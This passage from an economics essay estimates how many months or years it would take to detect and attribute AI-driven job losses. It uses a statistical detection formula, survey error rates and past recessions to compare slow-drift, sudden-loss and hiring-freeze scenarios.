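The delay in each case has three parts: the time agencies take to publish a figure (publication), the time economists take to tell the change from noise (detection), and the time they take to establish that the losses are structural and that AI caused them (attribution).

### A formula for steady drift

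Suppose an economist records the gap between unemployment in exposed occupations and in all others every month. The gap grows by d percentage points a month, and each monthly figure also contains a random error with a standard deviation of s points. The economist fits a straight line through T months of data. The standard error of the line's slope is approximately:

SE = s × √(12 / T³)

The error shrinks quickly as T grows, because each extra month adds data and also gives the drift more time to move the gap.

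In a 5 percent test, the economist reports a drift only if the slope is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there were no drift, chance alone would produce such a slope one time in twenty. For a real drift to pass the test 80 percent of the time (80 percent power), it has to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s × √(12 / T³) and solving for T gives:

T = (12 × 2.8² × s² / d²)^(1/3)

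With s at 0.3 points, a drift of 0.02 points a month takes about 28 months to detect, and a drift of 0.1 points a month takes about 9. Because of the cube root, a survey eight times as large would only halve the detection time T.

### The slow case with real survey errors

The value of s can come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* (2026), which lists how far each figure must move to be statistically significant at the 90 percent level. For the national unemployment rate, a six-month change must reach 0.27 points. That threshold is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error of the change is 0.164 points. Households answer the survey for four months, drop out for eight and return for four, so no household is in two samples six months apart. The sampling errors in the two months are therefore roughly independent, and the standard error of a single month's rate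 is 0.164 / √2, or about 0.12 points.

Smaller groups have larger errors. Anthropic puts unemployment in the most exposed quarter at about 3 percent, which implies about 4.5 percent for everyone else. Adjusting the national error for group size and unemployment gives about 0.20 points for the exposed quarter and 0.14 for the rest. The error in the gap follows from a formula in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*:

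s = √(0.20² + 0.14²) = 0.24 points

A quarter of a point a year is 0.021 points a month, so T is about 23 months.

Falling response rates have already added to the delay. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) compares two months with similar unemployment. From the earlier month to the later one, the response rate fell from 73.7 to 67.4 percent, and the monthly change needed for statistical significance rose from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points. An increase of that size in s makes T about 11 percent longer.

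### Why the real wait is longer

The formula treats each month's error as independent, but most households in one month's sample are also in the next. If the survey happens to pick too many unemployed people in May, it will probably still have too many in June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' thresholds show how strong this effect is. A one-month change needs only 0.21 points to be significant, compared with 0.27 for six months, which implies that errors in neighboring months have a correlation of about 0.4 (1 − 0.21² / 0.27²). An older guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018), implies the same figure. The correlation is about 0.14 at three months and presumably about 0.27 at two. Over a long series, these correlations multiply s² by:

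1 + 2 × (0.4 + 0.27 + 0.14) = 2.6

T grows by the cube root of 2.6, from 23 months to about 32.

The business cycle is a bigger problem. Suppose a recession doubles unemployment in both groups, from 3 to 6 percent in exposed occupations and from 4.5 to 9 percent in the others. The gap between them would grow by 1.5 points, enough to offset six years of slow displacement. Something like this happened in the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among less exposed workers, according to Anthropic. A recovery narrows the gap, which can look like damage from AI.

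If milder swings typically move the gap by 0.2 points, and a tenth of each swing fades every month, T rises to about 48 months. Swings of 0.3 points raise it to about 62 months.

Exposed occupations may also rise and fall together, so that hundreds of them provide only a few independent comparisons. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) describes an extreme example from research on AI-related hiring, where the data were equivalent to only 2.3 independent groups. The multiplier in that case was about 9 instead of 2.8, which would more than double T.

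The wait, T, would be more than a third shorter if economists knew exactly how large the gap was before the drift began, because the 12 in the formula would become 3. But the pandemic distorted the years before ChatGPT too much for them to measure the gap that precisely.

Actual studies suggest that about four years is realistic. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers and found that the unemployment gap had widened by an average of 0.21 points between November 2022 and January 2026, with a 95 percent range from −0.15 to 0.58. A drift of a quarter of a point a year would have produced an average of about 0.4 points over that period, which is within the range, so the slow case could already be under way without anyone being able to show it.

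That range implies a standard error of about 0.19 points, so the average change would have to reach about 0.5 points to be detected reliably. A quarter-point drift would take a little over four years to produce that change. Anthropic roughly estimates that its method could detect a difference of about 1 point, which the same drift would take eight years to produce.

Employment figures are no more conclusive. Workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. Meng and Chen asked whether the household survey could rule out the possibility that employers had turned all of that saved time into lower employment. Under their assumptions, neither of their two main comparisons could rule this out, so finding "no clear effect" in these data is compatible with a good deal of displacement.

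Attributing the losses to AI would then take another two to five years, at a reasonable guess. The China shock took 10 to 15 years to gain acceptance as a cause of job losses, about five of them after the first draft of the main study. Attribution should be faster for AI because economists are already looking for its effects.

### The sudden case

When national unemployment rises by 2 points in a year, d is 0.167 points a month and s is 0.12, so T is about four months. Overlapping samples are not a problem over such a short period, because interviewing the same households again makes quick changes easier to measure. The Sahm rule would also reach its threshold in the fourth month if unemployment had been flat before the rise.

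Weekly unemployment claims could show the job losses sooner. If all 3.4 million people were laid off and applied for benefits, weekly new claims would be about 66,000 higher, an increase of roughly a third. The pandemic first appeared in the claims data as a similar increase, of 71,000, in the week ending March 14, 2020. In the year before, claims had never changed by more than 31,000 from one week to the next.

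A week later, claims jumped from 282,000 to 3,283,000. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) came out on March 26, five days after the week ended, and attributed the increase to COVID-19, which nearly every state that commented had mentioned. The following week's figure was 6,648,000. The Department of Labor later raised it by 219,000, which was as large as a normal week's total but only 3 percent of the revised figure, and the change did not affect the conclusion.

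The household survey took longer to show the losses. Its March interviews covered the week of March 8 to 14, before most of the layoffs. The full collapse first appeared in the April unemployment rate of 14.7 percent (IndustryWeek, 2020), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in early May, about six weeks after the record claims.

The official announcement of a recession came later still. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) placed the economy's peak in February, just over three months earlier. (The NBER is the National Bureau of Economic Research.)

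The recession that began in December 2007 is a better guide to the sudden case, because unemployment rose from 5 to about 7 percent during 2008. The NBER's dating committee took eleven months to announce the recession. According to its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), payroll employment had fallen every month since the peak. But GDP had risen slightly in the first two quarters of 2008, and manufacturing and trade sales had not peaked until June. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred, to avoid major revisions to its dates.

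AI could make the output figures even more confusing. If firms produced more with fewer people, GDP would keep growing while employment fell, and the committee might never declare a recession.

The cause would also be less obvious than in 2020, when governments were closing businesses. In their comments on claims, states mostly name industries, such as transportation or food services, rather than causes.

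Economists would quickly learn which occupations were affected. If all the losses fell on the exposed quarter of workers, that group's unemployment rate would rise from 3 to 11 percent in a year, and the gap with other workers would be clear within about three months. Economists would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a collapse in AI investment that put programmers and financial staff out of work. After 2008, they took about two years to produce good evidence against the view that the job losses were structural. Identifying a sudden loss caused by AI as structural could plausibly take six months to two years.

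### The hiring freeze

The unemployment rate barely helps to detect a hiring freeze. The official figure that comes closest to measuring one is the number of unemployed people looking for their first job. In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 778,000 of them, and a change over nine months would have to reach 154,000 to be statistically significant. If a freeze shut 300,000 people out of a first job in that time, and half of them stayed at university or stopped looking, the count would rise by only 150,000.

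Economists can count employed young people instead. Suppose about six million people aged 22 to 25 work in exposed occupations and another six million work in other occupations. The household survey would reach about 1,800 people in each group, and the monthly error in the ratio between the groups would be roughly 4 percent.

In ADP's payroll records, the gap grew by 19 percentage points in the 43 months to June 2026, or 0.44 points a month. At that rate, the household survey would take about 20 months to detect the change. It would take nearly five years at the much slower rate in the American Community Survey, which was 2.2 percent over two years. Overlapping samples lengthen both delays by about half, the first to two and a half years and the second to seven. The overlap adds more delay here than it does for unemployment because people stay in work longer than they stay unemployed.

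The evidence so far is about as unclear as this implies. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared young and older workers in exposed and other jobs, using data from the household survey up to September 2026. In the national totals, young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind by about 12 percent. When they gave equal weight to each combination of occupation and state, the figure dropped to 2 percent and was indistinguishable from zero.

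Payroll records are faster. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the decline became significant only in 2024 after adjusting for events at each firm. The first version of the study came out in August 2025, so detection took between about one and three years from ChatGPT's release. The data now arrive monthly, and Fortune (2026) reported in late June that the dashboard already covered April.

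Attributing job losses to AI is the hard part. In government wage records, Meng and Chen found that young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16 percent by the end of 2025. But they also found similar declines of 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the one that began in 2007, long before generative AI. Employers seem to cut junior hiring in exposed industries whenever the economy is weak, so this pattern alone isn't enough to identify AI as the cause.

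Employment of older workers in those industries, however, fell in both earlier periods and seems to have risen slightly in the latest one, which an ordinary downturn would not explain well. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen themselves say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they can't yet settle the cause. More than a year has passed since their first version, and better comparisons of firms could take several more years. Broad agreement seems likely to come two to five years after detection.

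### The total delay

Measured entries come from release schedules or past events, calculated ones from the drift formula, and judged ones from the comparisons with earlier shocks.

| Case | Publication | Detection | Attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 5 days to 3 weeks (measured) | 3 months (calculated) to 11 months (measured) | 6 months to 2 years (judged) | 9 months to 3 years |
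| Slow loss | 3 weeks (measured) | 2½ to 5 years (calculated) | 2 to 5 years (judged) | 5 to 10 years |
| Hiring freeze | 6 weeks to 9 months (measured) | 1 to 3 years (measured) | 2 to 5 years (judged) | 3 to 8½ years |

The totals assume that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Economists usually study causes while still debating the size of a change, so the lower half of each range is more likely. But the measured detection time for the hiring freeze starts at ChatGPT's release and assumes that AI caused the gap, which could be wrong.

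In the slow case, institutions would take 5 to 10 years to recognize the job losses, and by then between half a million and a million more people would be unemployed. Forecasters learn about productivity at a similar pace, taking 5.7 years to recognize half of a new trend.

Attribution takes the most time in the sudden case and the hiring freeze. In the slow case, detection takes about as long as attribution. Publication is a small part of the total delay in all three cases, so releasing the same figures a week or two sooner would make almost no difference.

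An earlier indicator would help more in some cases than in others. In the sudden case, weekly unemployment claims could reveal the losses after about one month instead of four. Those three months would help a central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year, but the bank would still not know whether lower rates could bring the jobs back.

For slow losses, even perfect counts would speed up detection only slightly. With cyclical swings of 0.2 points, removing all sampling error would cut T from 48 months to about 43. If the perfect counts came from wage records, which take months longer to publish, the delay would cancel out this gain. Economists would gain more by comparing exposed occupations with others that normally rise and fall at the same time. If this halved the cyclical swings, T would drop to about 36 months without any new data. Job postings might give another six to twelve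 months' warning, but with more false alarms.

Economists can shorten the delay most in the case of the hiring freeze, and they have already done most of this by using payroll records. These records can reveal a freeze one to four years before the household survey does. Without them, economists might only now be starting to suspect that young people in exposed occupations had fallen behind.
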